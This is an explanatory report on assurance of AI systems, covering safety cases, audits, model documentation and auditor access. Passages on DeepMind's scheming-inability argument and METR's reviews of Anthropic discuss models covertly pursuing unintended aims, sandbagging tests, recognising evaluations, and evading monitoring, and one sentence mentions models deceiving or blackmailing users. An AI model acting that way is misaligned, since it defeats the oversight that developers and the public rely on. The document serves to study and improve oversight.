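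Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as AI takes over more of a system, developers try harder to make the AI itself trustworthy. They think this is the wrong response, because nobody understands in detail how these models work and further training can't remove a huge number of defects that are each rare. They want engineers to treat the AI as an untrusted component and check it from outside with a guard, which could be conventional software or a different kind of AI. They also want regulators to require such protections in high-risk uses, and suppliers to share their assurance evidence with the organisations that bear the risk.

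This advice works best for systems that rely least on AI. Conventional software can check a car's distance from an obstacle, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard even to define a correct result for an assistant's open-ended work. The guard may then need to be another AI, which also has to be assured. They also accept that some harms come from a system's capabilities rather than its failures, and a guard that looks for errors won't prevent those. They considered artificial general intelligence remote and wanted policy to concentrate on systems slightly more capable than those of 2025. That part of their advice is now out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

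### Six conditions for authorising a deployment

Konrad and colleagues, writing in May 2026, turn a similar view into a list of requirements. They argue that ability in one task is a poor guide to ability in the next. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Authority to use a model should therefore apply to one kind of use, under six conditions. The examples for the sepsis alarm are invented:

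| Condition | Problem it addresses | Example for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Ability varies between similar tasks | Approval covers only adults on general wards |
| Independent checks | A supplier's own evidence may be incomplete | Outside testers compare alerts with diagnoses |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | The hospital counts missed cases every month |
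| Accountability | Someone must answer for harm | The hospital names a responsible executive |
| Contestability | Affected people notice errors that testers miss | Patients can ask for reasons and a review |
| Revocation | New evidence should be able to end the use | A manager must suspend the alarm if it catches under 80% of cases |

Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it with enough documentation and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

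$$VC_{\min} = \min(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_6)$$

A single 0 therefore blocks the deployment, however good the rest is. This standard would be hard to meet in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that only 62 (9%) had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

They compare their scheme to the way society treats surgeons. Surgeons may operate without anyone having a theory of how their brains work, because society relies on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to stop them. The comparison is useful but supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. A medical licence belongs to the surgeon, and a hospital then decides which procedures she may perform there, which resembles approving a model and then approving each use of it. Unlike a surgeon, a model can also make the same mistake in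 many hospitals at once.

A larger weakness is that none of the six conditions sets a minimum standard of performance. A hospital could meet them all with a model that misses most cases of sepsis, at least until it discovered the problem through monitoring. Konrad and colleagues say that meeting the conditions only permits an institution to consider a deployment, so someone still has to decide whether the model is good enough.

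### Can the user of a model answer for it?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may put the burden on the wrong party. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that people who use the most advanced general-purpose models can rarely detect, let alone repair, dangerous properties that arose in training. Users may even be the victims, if a model deceives or blackmails them. Rules on use can also create paperwork for many businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

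The Epic case supports part of this objection. Michigan's researchers could not repair Epic's model, but they had the patients' records and could use them to show that it was failing. This suggests that the hospital should answer for the claim about its wards, and the supplier for what it tells the hospital about the model and for correcting known faults. A small hospital without a research team would still need outside help to do its part.

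Published parameters are a harder problem, because anyone can copy and alter them and the developer can't recall them. Konrad and colleagues reply that each organisation that builds such a model into an important process becomes its "deployer of record", with its own duties, though they concede that enforcement gets harder. This works for a hospital, which a regulator can visit, but not for someone secretly planning an attack. In that case, the last decision for which anyone can be held accountable is the decision to publish. The developer should have to justify that decision with an argument covering whatever people could realistically do with the model, which in practice means assessing the model itself.

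A persuasive file could also lead people to use a bad model. The 737 MAX had been certified, and Epic's customers had an information sheet with respectable figures. An evidence-based scheme therefore needs a rule that good evidence about other matters can't make up for failing an independent test of the model's minimum performance for the stated use. Konrad and colleagues leave this rule out.

### Regulating the developer instead

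Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third target, the company that develops the most advanced models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They would keep rules on models and uses but rely on them less.

Critics of regulating models think it is hard to write a law that picks out the right ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. If a law named dangerous properties instead of computing power, developers would have a reason not to look for them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025)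 adds that newer models soon surpass today's most advanced ones, and that developers keep altering models after release.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two of a developer's models could also be dangerous together if one acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise banks as institutions because one failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

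This is a strong case for supervising the largest developers, and it fills a gap in both forms of assurance but doesn't replace them. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems such as image classifiers, so their proposal wouldn't cover the company behind the sepsis alarm. A spending threshold could also miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. And a company that is accountable under the law still needs something to show, including evidence about its models and how people use them.

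### Identical weights in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals run the same sepsis model. In both, it flags 80% of patients who develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. The first hospital is a cancer centre where 10% of patients develop sepsis, while in the second 1% do. Among 1,000 patients, the cancer centre gets 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. The second hospital gets 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so its staff must check about 13 flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

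By assumption, the model is equally accurate at both hospitals, so a reviewer can't decide from its error rates alone which hospital should use it. The decision also depends on how many nurses each hospital has and how much sepsis they already catch without the model, so each hospital needs its own claim.

But if the cancer centre discovers that the model fails for patients on dialysis, the second hospital needs to know that day, and it may have no contact with the centre. The supplier knows who runs the model, so it should have to trace every copy and warn every user. Separate safety cases in each hospital would not ensure this without a duty attached to the shared model.

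### New weights under an old dossier

Suppose the company retrains its model with the same data and method but a new random seed, gets the same overall score and ships it with the old safety case. In the subgroup test described earlier, the original model caught 170 of 200 septic patients, including 24 of the 40 who were eighty or older. The new model could also catch 170 of the 200, but only 18 of the 40 older patients. The old safety case would be wrong about the older patients, although every record of the training method might still be accurate.

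Model-based assurance handles changes to a model's parameters well, since it treats the changed model as a different one that needs new tests. An evidence-based reviewer should reach the same result by asking which evidence depends on the parameters. The reviewer can probably keep the list of hazards and the drills with nurses, but not the test results.

Winther and Fredriksen describe an exception, an industrial plant in which a separate, proven safety system prevents accidents. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor that returns control to the old software if the AI performs badly. The AI could then keep learning, with its parameters changing every day, as long as the engineers show that neither it nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system. The sepsis alarm has no equally independent protection, because the nurses who do the routine rounds also receive the alerts.

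### An excellent model with no records

Finally, suppose a hospital obtains a model that catches 95% of sepsis cases in its past records, with few false alerts, but nobody knows who trained it or on what data. If the hospital sees three cases a day, this model would give timely warning of about 130 more cases a year than a fully documented model that catches 83%. Patients could die if the hospital rejected it for lack of documentation.

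The missing records matter because the hospital's past patients may have been in the training data, in which case the 95% is weak evidence about future ones. The hospital can address this doubt by running the model silently on new patients for several months. If the model still catches 95%, including among older patients and on each ward, the hospital could build a reasonable case for using it alongside routine rounds. The hospital would have to accept that no supplier will explain or fix a failure, and that it alone will be accountable for the result. An airline could not do the same with an undocumented flight-control system, because no feasible trial would be long enough to replace the missing evidence.

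## Criticisms of safety cases and their record

A company that needs a safety case before it can sell a product has a reason to write a favourable one, and its reviewers may lack the time or knowledge to object. The safety case for a British military aircraft is the best-documented example of what can follow.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, told a nuclear industry audience that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire extinguisher.

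Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* traces the danger to design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The original aircraft had a duct that carried hot air between the engines. Engineers later added a cooling pack fed by the same hot air, and then permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which could spill fuel nearby.

A safety case is meant to find such dangers, and the Nimrod had one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, listed and assessed the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team then dealt with those that remained, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

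BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of the inquiry's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". This hazard probably destroyed the aircraft, and anyone who looked it up could have seen that the work on it was unfinished.

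At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed its work on the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that neither the project team nor QinetiQ had properly read BAE's reports before accepting them. The project team later classified hazard H73 as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

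Part of the explanation is that those involved already believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that this belief turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems responded to the inquiry by saying the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but a safety case with 40% of its hazards open would have been inadequate even if the aircraft had never caught fire.

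Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter, easily understood "risk cases" written by the operator itself. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), his statement on the ministry's response, Haddon-Cave reported that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry reviewed the risk case idea and rejected it.

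### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest, competent engineers as well as careless ones.

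The sepsis alarm's first test could have gone wrong in this way. The testers had no particular reason to question a result that met the target. A laboratory manager who had not written the safety case questioned it.

Leveson proposes reversing the goal, so that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. They start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. For the sepsis alarm, they would ask how a patient could develop sepsis and go six hours without a nurse noticing. The laboratory result might be late, the phone's battery might be flat, or the patient might be in a bed that the software still lists as empty. Testing the model on past records might reveal the first of these problems, but not the other two.

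Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists but deny that safety cases are especially prone to it. An engineer who runs tests to get a product approved has the same motive as one who writes a safety case, and a pass mark alone gives readers less chance to see the engineer's assumptions. Tim Kelly, who helped develop Goal Structuring Notation at York, himself complained in 2008 about safety cases that teams write and then leave unused. The countercases in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 are similar to Leveson's remedy.

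This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases are worse than other methods, but a weaker one on incentives, because the organisation that wants approval usually chooses who writes the countercase and decides which of its points are credible. The difficulty is an old one. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Lord Cullen wrote that a company should produce a safety case primarily to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily to convince the regulator. A company that wrote one for itself would have less reason to hide problems, but it would still know from the start what conclusion it hoped to reach.

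### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Leveson pointed out that most papers on them gave opinions or instructions for writing them rather than data on their effectiveness. In 2017 David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill published a year-long study for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Much of that evidence was professional experience, which has some value, but engineers who have spent their careers writing safety cases may not be impartial about whether the work was necessary.

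Accident records can't easily settle the question either. Even if North Sea platforms became safer after Britain required safety cases in 1992, other changes at about the same time could explain the improvement. A new regulator had taken over responsibility for offshore safety the year before, and Cullen's recommendations covered much besides safety cases.

Serious accidents are also too rare to show a modest effect. Suppose an industry had ten in the decade before it adopted safety cases and five in the decade after. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 15 accidents would have been equally likely to fall in either decade, and there would have been about a 15% chance of five or fewer falling in the second. The halving could therefore easily be luck.

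It should be easier to study whether safety cases improve reviewers' judgement, because researchers could run an experiment. They could give one group of reviewers a safety case for the sepsis alarm and another group the same evidence as ordinary reports, with the four-hour laboratory delay hidden in both. If 50% of reviewers with ordinary reports and 70% of those with the safety case found the problem, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 186 experienced reviewers in a specialised field would be expensive, which may be one reason such trials are hard to find.

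Existing research is mostly about flaws in the arguments. In 2006, William Greenwell, Knight and two co-authors found fallacious reasoning in all three of the real safety arguments they examined. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating numerical confidence in a safety case. They found that the methods' inventors usually supported them with an illustrative example instead of an experiment, and that the methods could give implausible results. These findings don't show that reviewers would do better without safety cases, since ordinary reports may contain as many bad arguments and make them harder to spot.

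### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Safety cases for general-purpose models have a much shorter record. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two main premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
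2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the second premise with tests, and the first with published research and its own analysis of possible threats. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but a mistake in the first would undermine the argument whatever the tests of Gemini's stealth and awareness showed.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) assesses the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. The reviewers followed Leveson's remedy by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

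The reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming in its paper. DeepMind didn't specify whether "the model" meant only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. It applied the argument to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

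Barrett and colleagues then attacked the first premise. DeepMind had claimed that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, the damage came from a single change that people with privileged access made without hiding anything, and that ordinary controls failed to stop.

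Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example by their definition, though one is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The CrowdStrike case doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such damage deliberately, because a scheming model would still have had to get a harmful change past whatever checks Google used. But that might take much less stealth than the premise implies, in which case DeepMind's tests for the highest level of human stealth would be testing for more than a model needs.

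The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached a similar view of its situational awareness. Two of the reviewers tried the Assurance 2.0 method of weighing evidence and found that the exercise helped them think, but that its outputs were not directly useful. They considered the probabilities too subjective to publish.

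The reviewers also wrote three countercases. In one, they argued that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In another, they criticised the comparison with human employees because, for example, copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once and can produce more work than people have time to check. In the last, they objected that DeepMind had offered evidence about the model but none about the organisation and processes that produced it.

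Some of these criticisms depend on how DeepMind meant to use the argument. The reviewers judged it by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or only as research. Missing evidence about the organisation would matter much less in a research paper, but an undefined threshold for harm is a problem in either case.

The review is better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than for Assurance 2.0 in particular, because Bloomfield helped to invent the method and no second team reviewed the same argument without it. Such scrutiny can also be slow. The review appeared almost a year after DeepMind published its argument, and Google had moved on to newer models by then.

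### Arguing for a finished model

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that safety cases for advanced AI have a more basic flaw. Most start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Testing what happens when a bird hits the engine is one of many steps in that process.

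On this view, a developer should start the safety case before training and use it to guide development. A developer worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, could change the training data or methods. It could also reconsider a new design that would hide the model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. A safety case written just before release is too late to influence either decision.

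Feakins and colleagues also question the usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI, that other dangerous industries use them. This reason supports their use only if AI developers adopt the methods as well as the name. The York researchers found one template that supported the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim, even though the connection was far from obvious. And because there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents in other industries, even following those industries' methods faithfully would provide only modest reassurance.

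The comparison with engines is limited because AI developers can predict much less about a model from its design than engineers can about an engine. Assurance will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than it does in aviation. Developers could still record and justify many of the decisions they make before those tests.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that trying to write a safety case would be bad for researchers' reasoning because it would put them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about its risks. Leveson makes a similar complaint, but Greenblatt also expects that companies will be unable to make a strong case for the most capable models and will often proceed anyway. An honest account of the dangers would then be more useful than a strained argument for safety.

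Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases, done properly, consist largely of collecting evidence about risks during development. This only partly answers Greenblatt, because a team that gathers evidence from the start still knows that the company can release the model only if the team concludes in the final document that it is "acceptably safe".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes a position similar to Greenblatt's. She helped write an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists could judge the investigators too. Outsiders would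 probably learn more from this than from checking a weak argument line by line. But someone still has to decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a model, and the reasons for that decision would amount to a safety case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies, on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and its tests. The report also lists its limitations, including that models may recognise when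 they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

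This might reassure readers that the July models weren't dangerous, but it is much less reassuring about the next models. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reason gets weaker with each improvement, and developers are working hard to improve them. DeepMind's inability argument has the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

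Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR found similar problems in other reports from Anthropic. Its March review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 found weak reasoning in places and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might undermine the assessment of its alignment (METR, 2026, published with an update). In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. For the August report, METR had extensive non-public data on the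 same subject. It agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Faults in the method and faults in its use

One way to separate faults in the method from faults in its use is to ask whether a team that followed the method properly would still have them. Most of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case was a fault of use. The company left 40% of the hazards open and told its customer that the work was complete, and the customer approved reports it hadn't read. No method for writing safety cases allows either. DeepMind's failure to define its system and threshold is also a fault of use, since a safety case has to state what it covers. So is the habit of starting a safety case after the model is finished,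 because the older industries expect it to begin with the design.

Other faults would remain even if everyone did the job well. A safety case can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, though it can make unfinished work on a known hazard easy to see, as the Nimrod's did. Authors can add a claim that their list of hazards is complete, but the evidence is usually that several knowledgeable people looked and found nothing more. The method also contributes to confirmation bias by giving authors a conclusion to defend, and countercases reduce that bias but don't remove its cause.

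Proper review also takes a lot of work. A single round of criticism of one published argument took four person-months, with little involvement from the developer. A regulator that received dozens of cases a year would need a large expert staff. Inspectors on a small staff would be under pressure to skim the reports, as the Nimrod's reviewers did.

Hidden aims and deliberate underperformance are hard to rule out with or without a safety case. A scheme that approved models on test scores alone would depend on the same tests and have no obvious place to record the doubt.

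To limit the bias, the hospital could have the senior ward nurses, who would have to deal with the sepsis alarm's false alerts, choose who writes the countercase, rather than the managers who want to install the alarm. The writers could report directly to the executive who has to approve it.

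## Documentation, audits and auditors' access

Whoever writes the countercase for the sepsis alarm will need to know how the company built its model and what its tests found. The hospital can't observe most of this itself, so it depends on the company's documents and on anyone the company has allowed to check them.

### Four kinds of record

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It is a short document in which developers give a model's version, intended use, test data and results, preferably reported separately for different groups of people. A datasheet is the equivalent document for a dataset. It covers who collected the data and why, what the data contain, how they were cleaned and labelled, and which uses to avoid.

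Large AI companies have gradually moved from model cards to system cards, which also cover the rest of the product, such as its filters and tools. A technical file is documentation that a supplier prepares for regulators, and the public usually can't read it. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems.

| Record | What the sepsis company would put in it | What a reader would still not know |
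|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model version, intended patients, share of cases caught in each age group | How the alert software and the nurses perform |
| Datasheet | Hospitals that supplied records, method of labelling sepsis, known gaps | How well the trained model works |
| System card | Results for the model and the alert software, with their safeguards | What happens on a particular ward |
| Technical file | Design, data, test reports, risk management, human oversight, monitoring plan | What threshold and staffing the hospital chose |

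All four records could be accurate without showing that the alarm is acceptably safe. A model card might report that the model catches 83% of cases, but a safety case must also explain why that is enough for this hospital. A technical file comes closest because it includes a risk assessment, and a supplier could put a safety case inside it. But an inspector could check off every item in the file without asking whether together they justify using the alarm.

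Cards and datasheets also go out of date. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call them snapshots and propose adding an audit trail, a time-stamped log that nobody can alter undetected. The log would record technical changes, who approved them and who waived a check. In one of their invented examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions it had and who had approved it. Many organisations would have to piece this together from configuration files and emails.

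A log can exist without containing enough information to reconstruct a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether records are sufficient for this, using 64 artificial cases, many with deliberately damaged records. A rule that accepted the evidence whenever a log existed claimed more than the records supported in 75% of the cases. Because Solozobov introduced the damage, this figure doesn't estimate how often real logs fall short.

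### The argument inside the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, is about 60 pages, while its 2020 card for GPT-3 was one page. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what the GPT-5 card was meant to prove.

Two of the researchers, one with a background in safety and one in machine learning, marked every statement about something the system could do, couldn't do or had been protected against. A third, an expert in requirements for safety-critical systems, helped them settle disagreements in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They found 74 claims. They worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed to support, merged the duplicates and ended up with 22 requirements. For the requirement with the most support, they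 drew a diagram linking the conclusion to OpenAI's methods and evidence.

Of the 74 claims, 29 supported the requirement concerning help with chemical and biological weapons. Only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. OpenAI gave the results of a standard test of social bias but didn't define fairness. It described only planned research on users who become emotionally dependent on the system, so readers have no results to check.

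The diagram also showed that OpenAI had several lines of evidence about biological dangers but relied on a single assessment and on safeguards for chemical dangers, although it discusses both under one heading. Safeguards made up half of all the evidence in the diagram. Outsiders can't repeat much of the rest, because OpenAI kept some of the test material secret and described one group of testers only as 12 independent experts with PhDs. The secrecy may be justified, since the tests themselves could help someone build a weapon.

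Khuu and colleagues word nine of the 22 requirements as comparisons with earlier models. For example, GPT-5 should produce fewer false statements than its predecessors. These comparisons can help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a model can improve on a bad predecessor and still be unsafe. A safety case would need to include a limit on false statements for a given use and a justification for that limit.

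The researchers studied only the GPT-5 card and didn't interview OpenAI, so the requirements are partly guesses, and at least two look wrong. One is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities", although OpenAI tracks that ability as a danger. Another is that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological capability. OpenAI had decided, as a precaution, to treat its main reasoning model as highly capable in these areas, and argued that its safeguards made release acceptable. The heavy reliance on safeguards was therefore the core of OpenAI's argument, not an oversight. Still, if three specialists could misread the card's main argument after weeks of study, OpenAI had not made it clear enough.

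### Who carries out the audit

An audit compares an organisation's systems, records and claims with stated criteria. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published an influential method for companies to audit their own AI before release. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

For the sepsis alarm, the company's auditors would first set out what the alarm is for, whom it might harm and which of the company's principles apply. In the mapping stage, they would identify and interview the people who built and approved each part. They would then collect the documents, including the model card and datasheet, and note any that were missing. During testing, they would try to make the alarm fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. Finally, they would compare the results with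 the company's principles, agree with the developers on what to fix, and write a report. The company could then decide not to release the alarm.

Internal auditors can see almost everything and can get problems fixed early, but they work for the company that wants to sell the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

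A commissioned auditor is external, but the client usually chooses and pays the firm and negotiates what the auditor may see and publish. Even a non-profit reviewer may have to accept such terms, as METR did when it gave Anthropic a veto over publication. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument about scheming had more freedom but little help from the company.

A regulator can choose what to investigate and doesn't depend on the company for business. It may also be able to demand documents. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a regulator called in after an incident as the typical example of an investigator who starts with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise finds that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers often have to rely on queries. The most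 independent auditors therefore tend to have the least access, unless the law or a contract gives them more.

### What an auditor can check at each level of access

An auditor with "black-box" access to a model can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal computations, and "grey-box" access lies between the two. Access to documents, data and staff is sometimes called "outside-the-box" access, and an auditor may have it with or without access to the model's internals.

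| Access | A claim the auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The sepsis model stays accurate when blood-pressure readings contain small errors | Whether the test patients were also in the training data |
| Documents and interviews | The company investigated every failed test before release | Whether the documents are complete and true |
| Some internals, or permission to train the model further | A language model that refuses to discuss weapons also lacks the knowledge | Whether another method would have drawn the knowledge out |
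| Parameters and all internal computations | A stated property holds for every input in a defined range | Whether the property matters on the ward |
| Training data | The company kept its test patients out of training | How the model behaves with new patients |

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. An auditor could have found the laboratory delay that spoiled the sepsis alarm's first test by comparing the test data with the ward's records, without more access to the model. Documents would help less with a claim about hidden abilities in a general-purpose model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so their results depend on which prompts they try. Access to models' internals has exposed dangerous abilities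 that tests using only queries missed.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for these evaluations. For a minor update, it might be enough for evaluators to query the model and receive minimal information. For a large jump in ability, evaluators would need partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about data, tests and safeguards. Full access would suit the biggest advances, or cases where the release decision depends on the result.

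An evaluator who gets less information from a developer has to trust the developer more. In one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. That gave METR some reassurance, but an evaluator with the full internal reports could also look for mistakes in the tests and check whether the company had reported only results with its safeguards switched on.

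Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, they should normally get at least 20 business days. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the evaluators saw.

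Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer the model's size and design, and details of its safeguards would help an attacker. One solution is to let evaluators run their analyses on the developer's computers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access if evaluators can run any process on the model without copying its parameters.

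Even deep access to a model reveals little about whether its developer is honest. Brundage and colleagues therefore rate audits of the most advanced developers on four assurance levels, which cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. The first level matches current best practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. For now, anyone who relies on an audit of these companies also relies partly on the companies' own statements.

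### New York City's hiring law

*Null Compliance* describes New York City as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city passed the law in 2021 and, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

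The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 22.5% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

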